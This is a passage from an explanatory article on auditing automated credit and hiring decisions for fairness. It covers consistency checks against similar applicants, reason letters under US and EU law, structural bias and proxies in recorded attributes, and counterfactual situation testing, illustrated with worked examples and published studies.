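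However, Venable reports that the CFPB told Congress in spring 2026 that it was now looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. The CFPB is the main enforcer of ECOA at banks with more than $10 billion in assets. An overlap like the one between Hana and Karl is indirect evidence, so it may count for less at the CFPB than at the OCC, whose handbook still accepts it.

The change leaves a larger gap in the supervision of automated lending. If the hypothetical lender applied the postcode penalty from the earlier example without overrides, examiners would find no exceptions to ask about. They could still object if the lender had used the postcode as a stand-in for race. The OCC gives the example of a bank that calls it too risky to lend north of 110th Street, where most residents are Black. But under the CFPB's reading of ECOA, it would no longer be enough to show that the penalty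 fell mainly on one group.

### The reasons a US lender must give

Examiners can read everyone's files, but a refused applicant usually receives only a letter. Regulation B gives a US lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant. The lender must either state its specific reasons for refusing or explain that the applicant can ask for them. The reasons must be the ones it actually used, and the official commentary suggests giving no more than four. The 2026 rule changed other parts of the regulation.

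When a lender refuses an applicant because of a score, it needs to turn that score into reasons. In one method the commentary describes, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or slightly above the cut-off. For Ana, these people could be Ben, Eli and Fay.

| Factor | Ana's points | Average for Ben, Eli and Fay | Ana's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
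| Income | 30 | 32.7 | 2.7 |
| Debt | −10 | −11 | none |
| Years in job | 8 | 10 | 2 |

The letter would give income as the first reason and time in the job as the second. It wouldn't mention debt, because its reasons show only where Ana fell behind successful applicants, and Ana owes less than the other three do on average. Yet one of Ana's counterfactual explanations showed that paying off €2,000 of debt would have been enough to get the loan.

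The lender's method relies on other people's cases, but the applicant sees neither their records nor the averages. Examiners check whether the method is acceptable. They also check for cases where a low score sends an applicant to a stricter review and the applicant fails a requirement that higher scorers never face. In those cases, the lender's letter to the applicant must include explanations of both the low score and the failed requirement.

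### Explanations under EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice explained what this means on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). After an automated credit check, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month.

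The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and understandable, so giving the customer a complicated formula isn't enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

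The court also ruled that if the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data, the company can't simply refuse to disclose it. It must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. This could allow disclosure in a particular case, but it doesn't give applicants a general right to see similar people's files.

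Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation from the organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are on the high-risk list. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR right, this right can apply when a loan officer makes the final choice.

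Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this right, set out in Article 86, applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal would not change the start date of Article 86, but it would postpone the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, on which Article 86 depends. If the delay were adopted in that form, it would be debatable whether applicants could use the right before the classification rule applies.

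None of these three sets of rules entitles Ana to see Ben's or Gus's file. An applicant who sues may be able to get comparable files through the court, usually with limits on who can read them.

### Showing similar people without exposing them

Ben's record would show Ana his income and debts, and that he had applied for a loan. Even without his name, the other details could identify him. The search for similar cases makes this more likely, because it picks out people who resemble the person asking and who may live or work nearby. Somebody could also submit several invented applications and collect different applicants' records each time.

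One partial remedy is to show ranges, such as an income of €3,000 to €3,500, and only when enough people share the same combination. This protects Ben better, but it may hide the difference that explains the decision. Ana and Ben would be in the same income range, so their different results would look unexplained.

Another option is to report totals, for example that the lender approved 6 of the 15 most similar applicants. Totals can also reveal a person's details if someone can request several of them. If the ten nearest applicants owe €10,300 on average and the nine nearest owe €10,000, the tenth owes €13,000. A lender can set a minimum group size, limit the number of requests or add small random errors to the answers. With only 15 people, however, errors large enough to protect each of them could also hide a real difference in treatment.

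Synthetic records avoid showing a real person's file. A program learns the patterns in the lender's data and invents applicants with similar combinations of attributes. Like generated counterfactuals, these records aren't evidence of how the lender treated anyone. Because the program learns general patterns, it may leave out rare exceptions such as Gus's override. If it instead copies an unusual record too closely, it exposes the real applicant.

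A consistency check usually works better if an independent reviewer sees the real files and tells the applicant the result. Bank examiners already work this way, and under the EU court's ruling, disputed material goes to an authority or a court for a similar reason. The reviewer could tell Ana that the lender approved someone with a lower income, a higher debt and less time in the job, and gave no adequate explanation. Ana would then have grounds for a complaint without learning who Gus is.

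## How biased attributes make unequal treatment look consistent

An independent reviewer may be able to read every file, but the files contain only what the lender recorded. Suppose Ana earns €3,000 a month but would earn €3,200 if her employer didn't pay women less than men for the same work. Nico, a new applicant whose employer pays fairly, also earns €3,000, owes €10,000 and has been in the job for four years. The lender's formula gives both applicants 28 points, so the lender refuses both.

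Their records are identical, so the distance between them is zero on any measure that leaves out sex. The woman and the man also got the same decision, so a consistency check detects no problem. If Ana's pay were not distorted, though, her record would match Ben's, and she would score 30 and get the loan, as he did.

Comparing Ana with Ben attribute by attribute doesn't expose the problem either, because Ben's extra €200 a month, which seemed a legitimate reason to accept him, is the amount Ana loses to discrimination.

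A lender that tries to correct this can look inconsistent under the check. If it treated Ana's pay as €3,200, it would accept her and still refuse Nico, and the check would show two identical records with opposite decisions.

### Recorded attributes and the qualities behind them

In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) distinguish the construct space, which contains the qualities a decision is meant to depend on, from the observed space, which contains the attributes people can observe and record. A college may want applicants with grit (perseverance towards a goal) but have only their answers to a questionnaire. An employer who wants to know how well someone understands a job may have to judge by years of experience.

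A search for neighbours can measure only the distance between records. This works if the records roughly match the qualities, an assumption that Friedler and colleagues call "what you see is what you get":

$$\bigl|\,d_{\text{qualities}}(x,y) - d_{\text{records}}(x,y)\,\bigr| \le \varepsilon$$

This must hold for every pair of people $x$ and $y$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number such as 0.01. If it does, a lender that gives similar decisions to people with similar records also gives similar decisions to people who really are similar, apart from a small error.

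Random errors that affect everyone in the same way make all decisions somewhat less fair, but ordinary statistical methods can deal with them. Structural bias is harder to handle, a term Friedler and colleagues use when recording distorts distances between groups more than distances within them.

Suppose five women and five men would have the same five incomes if employers treated them equally, but each woman earns €200 a month less than she should. All ten owe €10,000 and have been in their jobs for four years, so the lender accepts anyone with a recorded income of at least €3,200 a month.

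| Income without discrimination | Man's recorded income | Decision | Woman's recorded income | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3.0 | refused | 2.8 | refused |
| 3.1 | 3.1 | refused | 2.9 | refused |
| 3.2 | 3.2 | accepted | 3.0 | refused |
| 3.3 | 3.3 | accepted | 3.1 | refused |
| 3.4 | 3.4 | accepted | 3.2 | accepted |

Ana is the woman in the third row, and Nico is the man in the first. A woman and a man with the same recorded income always get the same decision, yet the lender accepts three of the men and only one of the women.

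The distance between a woman and a man can be wrong by as much as 0.5 on the scaled sum used earlier, in which €400 a month counts as 1. The distance between any two women is correct, because both have lost the same amount. Comparing Ana with other women would therefore not reveal the bias.

Friedler and colleagues show that no procedure can guarantee similar decisions for truly similar people when there is structural bias. This bias distorts the recorded distances between people, so a procedure that follows those distances will carry the distortion into its decisions.

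Nobody can measure the distortion directly, because the underlying qualities can't be observed. People who suspect structural bias therefore often also assume that the groups have almost the same distribution of the relevant qualities, so a gap between their records is a sign of distortion. Friedler and colleagues call this second assumption "we're all equal". Some people may believe it is true, while others may adopt it as a policy because they think people shouldn't suffer for things outside their control. If the groups do differ and the policy is unjustified, equalising their results will give the better-qualified group worse decisions than it deserves.

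### An attribute that is less accurate for one group

Credit scores are a well-studied example of an attribute that is more accurate for some groups than others. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) linked the credit records of 50 million anonymised US consumers to data on mortgages and personal characteristics, and tested how well a widely used score predicted who would default. For rejected mortgage applicants, they looked at defaults on other loans, such as car loans.

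The score predicted default 7% to 9% less well for minority or low-income mortgage applicants, based on a standard measure of how well a score separates people who default from people who don't. Training a separate model for each group made little difference. The files were less informative because these applicants tended to have fewer loans or a shorter credit history, and differences in the files' contents explained about half of the accuracy gap. Stanford HAI, a research institute, adds that people with thin files were especially hard to assess if they had one or two blemishes on their records.

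A biased score can pass a consistency check. Suppose 90 of every 100 reliable applicants in one group get high scores, but only 75 of every 100 in another. The rest have low scores, as do their nearest neighbours, and the lender refuses nearly all of them, so its decisions look consistent. Yet it refuses reliable applicants from the second group about two and a half times as often.

Blattner and Nelson estimate that making the scores equally accurate would roughly halve the gap in mortgage approval rates. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would go to people who had been refused even though lending to them made economic sense. These figures come from a model of how lenders decide, but they suggest that the lost accuracy has a large effect.

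### An attribute that past discrimination has lowered

Ana's income is correctly recorded as €3,000, and she can't use the missing €200 to repay a loan. A lender could reasonably argue that the record is accurate for its purposes, however unfair her employer is.

This argument depends on what quality the lender wants to assess. If it wants to know how much Ana can repay each month, her pay is good evidence. If it uses income as a sign of how capable or reliable she is, her pay understates that quality. Friedler and colleagues describe a similar choice for colleges, which might look for achievement at the time of admission or for potential regardless of upbringing. An exam score could be an accurate measure of achievement but a misleading measure of potential.

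Credit records can also preserve the effects of earlier decisions. Blattner and Nelson point out that people with less access to credit now will have less informative credit records later. If lenders wrongly refuse someone at 25, that person may therefore be hard to assess at 35. A lender can then truthfully say that it treats everyone with a similarly uninformative record the same way.

However, past refusals are unlikely to explain all of the differences in credit scores. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) find that scores differ widely by race, class and home town by the age of 25, mainly because of missed payments in early adulthood. In *Discussant Comments* on an earlier version of this research, Bogan (2025) puts the average gap between Black and White people at about 100 points.

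The 2025 version of *Credit Access in the United States* also tests the scores for bias in two ways, with opposite results. Black borrowers fall behind on payments more often than White borrowers with the same score, which suggests that their scores are too high. But among people who go on to repay, Black borrowers had lower scores than White borrowers, which suggests that their scores are too low. Both results can occur when the groups miss payments at different rates.

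A checker who matches applicants by credit score makes only the first kind of comparison. A Black applicant who would have repaid may have a lower score than a White applicant who would also have repaid, so the checker may never compare them.

### A proxy that puts the groups in separate neighbourhoods

An attribute can also hide unequal treatment by keeping two groups apart in the search for similar cases. Suppose the lender applies the postcode penalty from the earlier example to the north of a city, where most residents belong to an ethnic minority. If the checker's distance measure gives postcode a large weight, nearly all the nearest neighbours of an applicant from the north will also live there. The lender has penalised them too, so its decisions look consistent.

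Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, explains why even a careful checker might make this mistake. The checker might choose attributes by how well they predict the outcome, which seems sensible. If the outcome is more common in one group, group membership and many attributes correlated with it will help to predict the outcome. Members of different groups will then count as dissimilar under a distance measure built from the best predictors, so Dwork's condition will allow the classifier to treat them differently.

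Using another program to choose the attributes doesn't solve the problem, because someone must check that program for fairness too. Eva adds that several equally accurate programs could choose different attributes and so produce very different distance measures.

Waller and colleagues demonstrated the effect by planting a bias. They added an attribute to the Adult census data and gave each person a 0 or a 1 at random, with equal probability. They then replaced the classifier with one that used only this attribute and refused everyone with a 0.

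They found each refused person's nearest neighbours and flagged the case if any neighbour had a different decision. The last column shows how many people's decisions would look consistent, on average, if the planted attribute did not affect who counted as a neighbour.

| Neighbours | Flagged | Looked consistent | Expected to look consistent if the search ignored the planted attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
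| 5 | 56.4% | 43.6% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 76.8% | 23.2% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 85.3% | 14.7% | 0.003% |

The expected figures are the chance that every neighbour also has a 0. For five neighbours, this is 0.5⁵, or about 3.1%. The actual figures are much higher, almost certainly because the distance measure included the planted attribute.

A refused person with a 0 for the planted attribute might match 12 other people on every other attribute. Six of the 12 also have a 0, and six have a 1. Waller and colleagues measured distance by counting the attributes that differ, so the first six are at distance zero and the other six are at distance one. The five nearest neighbours therefore all have a 0, and the classifier refused all of them.

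A search for ten neighbours finds only six identical records, so it has to include four people at distance one. Some of them will probably have a 1, which would reveal the different treatment. If the distance left out the planted attribute, all 12 people would tie at distance zero, and the chance that five drawn at random all have a 0 would be less than 1%.

Waller and colleagues note that adding neighbours makes the check more like a comparison of whole groups. Ayoobi and colleagues also detected more of the bias they had planted against women when they used more neighbours. But a wider search also brings in less similar people, as in the invented bank example.

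This also affects how to read the earlier result that 70% of people with low predicted incomes were consistent with their neighbours. In the census data, 89% of women and 69% of men had low incomes. Because the distance measure included sex, it tended to compare women with other women, who were also more likely to have low predictions. Some of the predictions that matched those of neighbours may therefore still have depended on sex.

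### Outcome labels that are themselves biased

The labels that a classifier learns from can be biased even if every attribute is accurate. Binns imagines a bank whose clerks are more lenient with men who repay late. A clerk might record a man's loan as repaid on time and a woman's as late, even though both paid ten days after the deadline.

If a bank's labels are biased against women, a classifier trained on them could learn that attributes more common among women, such as a career break, predict late payment. It might then refuse everyone who has taken a career break, including men. A consistency check would find that the classifier treats people with career breaks alike. Testing the predictions against more of the bank's labels wouldn't reveal the bias, because those labels contain it too.

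The problem can remain even when the labels record events correctly. At the first of Fleisher's two universities, described earlier, the records of who succeeded may be correct, but they measure the effects of racism as well as the students' abilities.

Hiring tools can have the same problem if they learn from an employer's past choices. Harvard Magazine's *Confronting pitfalls of machine learning, artificial intelligence* describes a tool that Amazon developed in 2014 to identify software engineers it might hire. The tool soon began discriminating against women, and Amazon abandoned it in 2017. Biased labels are one possible cause. Such a tool could score similar applications similarly and still rank women's applications lower because of how they differ from men's.

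Biased labels can also distort the check. If the comparator pool contains labels instead of decisions, then when a classifier that has copied an old prejudice refuses a woman, its decision will match her neighbours' labels. If the checker uses the labels to choose the weights for the distance measure, the prejudice will influence who counts as a neighbour.

### Leaving out the protected attribute

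The simplest response is to remove sex or race from the distance measure. *iFair* (2018) does this in its version of the consistency score, comparing each person with ten neighbours chosen without the protected attributes. In the planted-bias experiment, leaving out the planted attribute should cut the share of refused people who look consistent with five neighbours from 43.6% to about 3%.

That works because the planted attribute was random, so it was unrelated to everything else in the record. Real protected attributes are rarely unrelated to the rest of the record. Ana's sex affected the outcome through her pay, so leaving out sex does not help her. Her record and Nico's are already identical without it.

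The checker could also leave out attributes correlated with sex, but Eva asks how much correlation would be too much. Pay would probably have to be left out, although it is one of the lender's best reasons for approving or refusing a loan. Without pay in the distance measure, the checker would compare people who owe similar amounts but have very different abilities to repay.

Giving closer neighbours more weight doesn't solve the problem either. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) does this instead of counting a fixed number of neighbours equally, which makes the comparison less dependent on an arbitrary cut-off. But it still measures closeness between recorded attributes, so Nico would be Ana's closest neighbour and count the most.

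The checker should keep the protected attribute in the file where the law allows, because situation testing and comparisons between whole groups depend on it.

### Comparing groups as well

In the table of ten applicants, comparing individuals with the same recorded income reveals no inconsistency, but comparing groups shows that the lender accepted 60% of the men and 20% of the women. This gap is worth investigating, but it doesn't prove unfairness, because a lender may have good reasons for accepting one group more often.

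Eva proposes judging such gaps by base rate tracking, which requires the difference between two groups' average risk scores to equal the difference between their base rates. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome the classifier predicts, such as defaulting on a loan.

Suppose a classifier predicts an average default risk of 14% for women and 10% for men. It passes the test if 14% of women and 10% of men actually default, but if 10% of both groups default, it has overestimated women's risk by four percentage points and fails.

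Eva argues that this follows the same idea as Dwork's condition, that a difference in treatment needs a proportionate difference to justify it, but avoids that condition's main weakness. The weakness is that there is no agreed way to measure how similar two people are for a particular decision, whereas two groups have base rates that one can compare. Eva therefore finds group criteria more promising, but allows that somebody may yet find a sound criterion for individuals.

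Base rate tracking, too, can miss unfair treatment. If a classifier swaps the scores of a well-qualified woman and a poorly qualified one, the average score for women stays the same, although the well-qualified woman has an obvious complaint. Comparing similar individuals could reveal the swap. Eva replies that the comparison would still need a defensible distance measure, and that if many such swaps occurred, other group measures, such as error rates, would detect them.

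Biased labels are a more serious problem for the test. If clerks record women's late payments more strictly than men's, women's recorded base rate will be too high and the classifier will pass. The classifier may also pass in Ana's case. If underpaid women really do default more often because they have less money, it can predict this accurately.

Eva thinks it is an open question whether higher scores for a disadvantaged group are unfair when discrimination caused the group's higher base rate. One possible answer is that the prediction is fair but the lender should still decide more favourably for members of that group. Eva notes that Dwork's condition does no better either way, because its distance measure is likely to rely on proxies for the group.

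### Whether individual and group fairness conflict

Many researchers treat fairness to individuals and fairness to groups as competing goals. Binns gives the example of an employer that adjusts a hiring program because it favours men. A man who then misses out on an interview complains that women with very similar qualifications got one. The adjustment makes the groups more equal but seems to break the rule that similar people should receive similar decisions.

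Binns argues that the real disagreement is about why the groups differ. Suppose a college finds that applicants from one group score 100 points lower on the SAT because of the adversity they face. It could aim for equal admission rates, which is a group measure, or it could add 100 points to those applicants' scores when comparing individuals, so that a 1500 from that group counts as similar to a 1600 from the other. Both methods are based on the same belief about the cause of the gap.

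If the college instead believes the gap reflects personal choices, it can compare applicants' raw scores. The corresponding group measure is equal calibration, under which a predicted 70% chance of graduating must be equally accurate for both groups, but their admission rates can differ.

Friedler and colleagues' later article, *The (Im)possibility of Fairness*, instead argues that group and individual fairness have fundamentally different goals. Binns's argument is more convincing for a case like Ana's, because comparing individuals can reveal the problem if the distance measure allows for the missing €200. Her adjusted record matches Ben's, so the different decisions need an explanation. But the two files don't show how large the adjustment should be, so any method of correcting the comparison has to estimate or assume it.

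If the lender made the adjustment and accepted Ana, Nico could object that their recorded incomes were the same. By Binns's reasoning, he would really be disputing the claim that Ana's employer underpays her. Payroll records of what the employer pays men for the same work could help settle that dispute.

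## Correcting the comparison when attributes are biased

If payroll records show that Ana's employer underpays women by €200 a month, a checker could compare her with men who resemble the applicant she would have been on fair pay, instead of with Nico.

In *Mutatis Mutandis*, Álvarez and Ruggieri (2024) illustrate this choice with Clara, a researcher whose university denied her tenure because she had published only 12 papers. Mike also had 12 papers and didn't get tenure, so comparing the two suggests no discrimination. But Clara is a mother, and mothers tend to lose more research time to childcare than fathers do. If motherhood reduced Clara's output by about six papers, Vincent, who got tenure with 18, might be a better comparison.

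Mike is a *ceteris paribus* comparator, meaning that all else is equal. Vincent is a *mutatis mutandis* comparator, chosen after making the appropriate adjustments. Álvarez and Ruggieri argue that either choice involves a judgement about what makes two people similar, and they don't claim that Vincent is the right choice.

### Counterfactual situation testing

Ordinary situation testing selects women and men whose attributes are close to Ana's recorded attributes. Alvarez and Ruggieri's counterfactual version selects the women in the same way, but selects men whose attributes are close to an estimate of what Ana's would have been if she were a man.

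The estimate comes from the kind of causal model that counterfactual fairness requires. In the simplest kind, the equation for each attribute has the form

$$X_j = f_j(\text{causes of } X_j) + U_j$$

where $X_j$ is the attribute, $f_j$ is the combined effect of its recorded causes, such as sex, and $U_j$ is the effect of everything else about the person. Suppose that sex affects only Ana's pay, so that, in thousands of euros a month,

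$$\text{income} = U - 0.2 \times \text{woman}$$

with "woman" equal to 1 for women and 0 for men. The adjusted record then takes three steps:

1. **Abduction** works out the person's background from the actual record. Ana earns 3.0, so $U$ is 3.2.
2. **Action** changes the protected attribute. Here, "woman" goes from 1 to 0.
3. **Prediction** recalculates everything that depends on that attribute while keeping the background the same. Ana's income becomes 3.2, and her debt of 10 and four years in the job don't change.

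The adjusted record is identical to Ben's. (In more complicated models, abduction gives a range of probable backgrounds instead of a single number.)

The checker now finds two groups of $k$ people. The control group contains the $k$ women nearest to Ana's actual record, and the test group contains the $k$ men nearest to her adjusted record. Both searches use the same distance measure. Ana's adjusted record is hypothetical, but everyone in both groups is a real applicant who received a real decision.

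If $p_c$ is the refusal rate in the control group and $p_t$ the rate in the test group, the checker flags Ana's case when

$$p_c - p_t > \tau$$

The tolerance $\tau$ is often zero. The difference is statistically significant if its lower bound, computed with the same formula as in ordinary situation testing, is also above $\tau$.

Suppose the lender refused 8 of the 10 women nearest to Ana. It also refused 7 of the 10 men nearest to her recorded profile, so the ordinary test gives a gap of only 0.1, with a lower bound of −0.22. It refused 3 of the 10 men nearest to her adjusted profile, which raises the gap to 0.5 and the lower bound to 0.18. An exact calculation is safer for groups this small. If the 11 refusals in this second comparison had fallen at random among the 20 people, the women would have received eight or more about 3.5% of the time.

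This design compares Ana's record only with other women's records, and her adjusted record only with men's. It therefore doesn't rely on the recorded distances between women and men, which unequal pay distorts. The causal model has to account for the difference between the two groups.

### Results against ordinary situation testing

Alvarez and Ruggieri first tried the method on the simulated loan applicants described earlier, whose data came from equations they wrote. In those equations, being a woman lowers salary by $15,000 on average and the balance by $5,700, mostly because lower earners save less. The bank's formula adds five times the balance to the salary, so these losses lower a woman's total by an average of 43,500.

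They also used the records of 21,790 US law school applicants. They made their own admission rule, a weighted sum of undergraduate grades and LSAT scores with a cut-off based on the entry requirements of a top law school. It admitted 2.3% of applicants. The table shows how many people each test flagged.

| Neighbours in each group | Loans, women: ordinary | Loans, women: counterfactual | Law school, non-white: ordinary | Law school, non-white: counterfactual | Law school, women: ordinary | Law school, women: counterfactual |
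|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 55 | 288 | 33 | 256 | 77 | 78 |
| 50 | 84 | 342 | 61 | 337 | 229 | 253 |
| 250 | 204 | 534 | 78 | 503 | 484 | 493 |

With 15 neighbours, the counterfactual test flagged all 55 women found by the ordinary test and 233 others. For those 233, the bank had refused 92% of the nearest women and 99% of the men with similar recorded finances, so the ordinary test showed no disadvantage. The bank had refused only 5% of the men near the adjusted records.

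Being a woman could never improve anyone's finances in this simulation, yet the ordinary test also found 45 women whom the bank seemed to favour, while the counterfactual test found none.

For women applying to law school, the two tests gave almost the same totals. With 15 neighbours, the ordinary test found 57 statistically significant cases, more than the 43 found by the test using adjusted records. The totals were probably similar because the causal model attributed only small differences in grades and test scores to sex, so the adjusted records were close to the real ones.

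The difference was much larger for women who were also non-white. With 15 neighbours, requiring separate evidence of discrimination by race and by sex identified 8 of these women, while treating non-white women as a single group identified 130. In the cases that only the single-group approach found, the rule had rejected 96% of the nearest women and 94% of the men in the test for sex alone, so those cases often failed to show both kinds of discrimination.

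More flags don't necessarily mean a more accurate test. We have good reason to trust the additional flags in the loan simulation, because Alvarez and Ruggieri knew exactly how much each woman had lost. Nobody knows the equivalent loss for the law school applicants.

### Flagging a decision that is counterfactually fair

Counterfactual fairness depends only on whether Ana's actual and adjusted records get the same decision. If unfair pay costs her €200 a month, the adjustment raises her score from 28 to 30 and the lender would approve her, so the refusal is not counterfactually fair. If it costs her only €100, her adjusted score is 29 and the lender would still refuse her, so the refusal is counterfactually fair.

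The lender may still have accepted many of the men near that adjusted record, because some of them scored 30 or more. If it refused 5 of the 10 men, the gap is 0.3. Counterfactual situation testing doesn't rely on a single pair, so it would flag Ana's case.

In the loan simulation, the decisions on 376 women failed the test of counterfactual fairness. To compare their method directly with this test, Alvarez and Ruggieri added each woman's own record to her control group and the adjusted record to her test group. With 15 neighbours, this version flagged all 376 women and 44 others whose decisions were counterfactually fair.

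The bank gave loans to all 44 of those women. It also accepted everyone in their test groups, including their own adjusted records, so refusing any of the 44 would have failed the test of counterfactual fairness. It refused about a third of the women in their control groups. The 44 women have no refusal to contest, but their flags are useful evidence about how the bank treats women near the threshold.

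### When the causal model is wrong

The result for Ana depends on the assumed effect of sex. In every case in the table below, the lender refused 8 of the 10 nearest women. The numbers of men refused are invented to fit each adjusted score.

| Assumed effect of being a woman | Adjusted income, debt and years | Score | Men refused | Gap | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0, 10, 4 | 28 | 7 of 10 | 0.1 | −0.22 |
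| €100 less pay | 3.1, 10, 4 | 29 | 5 of 10 | 0.3 | −0.03 |
| €200 less pay | 3.2, 10, 4 | 30 | 3 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| €200 less pay, and people borrow €1,000 more for every extra €100 a month | 3.2, 12, 4 | 28 | 7 of 10 | 0.1 | −0.22 |
| €200 less pay and one year less in the job | 3.2, 10, 5 | 32 | 1 of 10 | 0.7 | 0.44 |

When the assumed effect is zero, the method is the same as ordinary situation testing. The fourth row assumes the same pay gap as the third, but Ana's disadvantage disappears because the model also assumes that a better-paid Ana would have borrowed more. A lender and an applicant could each find a plausible model that supports their side.

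The lower bound does not protect against this, because it allows for chance in which neighbours the lender refused but assumes the adjusted record is correct. The method also usually assumes that no hidden factor affects two of the attributes, which is hard to test.

Alvarez and Ruggieri accept that there may be no true model of human behaviour. They see the causal model as a view of the problem that experts and the people affected should agree on together. Agreement would stop either side from choosing a model after seeing the result, but everyone could still be mistaken about the pay gap. They leave using several competing models to future work. Until then, a checker can calculate the result under each serious proposal and look for evidence, such as payroll records, that rules some of them out.

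They also acknowledge that the test can sound like a self-fulfilling prophecy, since a checker assumes that being a woman lowers income and then finds that a lender who relies on income disadvantages women. But adjusting a woman's record doesn't automatically lead to a flag. One woman in their loan example has a salary of $35,000 and less than $8,000 in the bank. The adjustment raises these to $50,796 and $13,852, but her total under the bank's formula is then about $120,000, still far below the $225,000 needed for a loan.

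A flag is only initial evidence of discrimination, as in ordinary situation testing. Alvarez and Ruggieri designed the counterfactual version for indirect discrimination, the closest equivalent in EU law to disparate impact in US law.

### Whether anyone can switch sex or race

In 2018, the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued against comparing people who differ only in skin colour, because race affects every other part of a person's life. Álvarez and Ruggieri take this as a reason to let the other attributes change along with race. But they acknowledge that Kohler-Hausmann largely opposes causal models of discrimination and is suspicious of attempts to measure "the" effect of race. They reply that this criticism comes without an alternative method, which is a fair practical complaint but doesn't answer the objection.

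How serious the objection is depends on which counterfactual the model has to estimate. The claim about Ana's pay is narrow and can be checked against payroll records. It is much harder to estimate what a Black applicant's file would contain if that person had been White. The model might have to change the family's wealth, the neighbourhood and the school, which makes it less clear that the resulting record still describes the same person.

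In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart offer principles for stating the hidden assumptions behind such questions. For Ana, one assumption is when she becomes a man. If it happens on the day she joins her employer, only her pay there needs to change. If she had grown up as a boy, she might have chosen another occupation, and there may be no good way to estimate her income or debt.

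Leben (2023), in *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions*, responds to these critics by claiming less for counterfactuals about race. On this view, such a counterfactual changes the features that most closely predict a person's race, not the race itself, to show whether those features affected the classifier's decision. This is a good defence of testing a classifier by editing its inputs, but it doesn't help to estimate what Ana would have earned.

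### Matching people on merit

Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, avoid causal models by matching each person with a real person from the other group. They compare only financial attributes, which must reflect a person's ability to repay, be legal to use and not be strong proxies for a protected attribute. Income and debt usually qualify, but postcode doesn't. The two people must also have the same recorded outcome, such as having repaid a loan.

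Popoola and Sheppard then compare the classifier's reasons as well as its decisions. Two applicants might both be approved, one mainly because of credit score and income and the other mainly because of employment history and collateral. Popoola and Sheppard calculate how much each attribute contributed to each person's score, treat each person's contributions as a vector scaled to length 1, and take half the distance between the two vectors. The result is 0 if the attributes contributed in the same proportions and 1 if the contributions were exactly opposite.

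Popoola and Sheppard tested this on German credit data, with gender as the protected attribute. Three existing methods for making outcomes fairer gave about 90% of people the same prediction as their match but for different reasons. Their own training method reduced that share to 17%, with a modest loss of accuracy. Some of the differences in reasons may be legitimate, since matched people rarely have identical records.

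This approach handles a proxy that puts the two groups in separate neighbourhoods, because the search excludes the proxy and always takes matches from the other group. It doesn't correct Ana's pay, since income counts as merit. If she and Nico had matching outcomes in the data, the method would pair them and find the same decision for the same reasons. It also can't correct an attribute that is less accurate for one group.

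Biased outcome labels could make the matches worse. If clerks are quicker to record women's payments as late, a woman who paid ten days late may be matched with a man who paid a month late. Popoola and Sheppard also note that lenders usually have no repayment outcome for people they refused, which limits the method's use for complaints like Ana's.

Studies also disagree about what counts as merit. On the Adult census data, Popoola and Sheppard exclude education because it may be a proxy for a protected attribute, while a hiring audit treats education as merit.

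### Neutralising proxies in the classifier

That audit is Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*. It compares an applicant's score with the score the same classifier gives after an edit. The edit sets protected attributes and their close proxies to the values of the group with the higher success rate, and leaves everything else alone:

$$\Delta = s(\text{original record}) - s(\text{edited record})$$

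A negative $\Delta$ means that the protected attributes and proxies lowered the score. The audit flags a case if the edit also changes the decision. The audit requires only enough access to run the classifier twice, without a causal model or distance measure.

Barach trained a classifier on the Adult data, treating a high income as success in a job application. The classifier used sex, race and being over 40 directly, and the audit neutralised these three attributes. Neutralising them changed 8% of decisions. It turned a rejection into an acceptance for 0.9% of applicants, whom Barach calls harmed.

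In one of these cases, the edit raised the applicant's score from 28.1 to 66.3. The audit's explanation attributed 9.8 points to sex, 7.2 to age and 4.5 to race. These add up to only 21.5 points of the 38-point difference, probably because the explanation comes from a simpler model than the classifier.

Barach reports that reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest score changes would find 55% of harmed applicants, while reviewing people by group would find 6%. This result is less useful than it seems because the two scores already show whether a decision changes. A reviewer could instead open the 0.9% of files where the edit turns a rejection into an acceptance.

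Reversing every decision that the edit changed didn't make the groups equal. Women's selection rate rose from 8% to 45% of men's, and non-white applicants' rate rose from 39% to 58% of white applicants'. Both are still below the threshold in the four-fifths rule, a US guideline that a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. Barach says the gaps remain because education and working hours, which the edit didn't change, are also correlated with sex and race.

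For the invented lender, the method would expose the postcode penalty. If Ben lived in the penalised area, his score would be 27 and the lender would refuse him. Changing only his postcode would restore the three lost points. The audit could also show that a classifier had learned from biased labels to penalise women directly. It would miss a penalty on career breaks unless someone had listed them as a proxy.

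It can't help Ana, though, because her lender's formula doesn't use sex, so there is nothing to neutralise. Treating pay as a proxy for sex would mean giving every applicant the same income, which would remove real differences in what people can afford to repay along with the €200 of discrimination. Counterfactual situation testing adds back only the estimated loss, so a woman who earns more than Ana still has the higher income after the adjustment.

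Neither method can recover information that a file never contained. If a credit score is less accurate for one group, a causal model can raise that group's scores by the average amount they are too low, but it can't identify which people with low scores are reliable.

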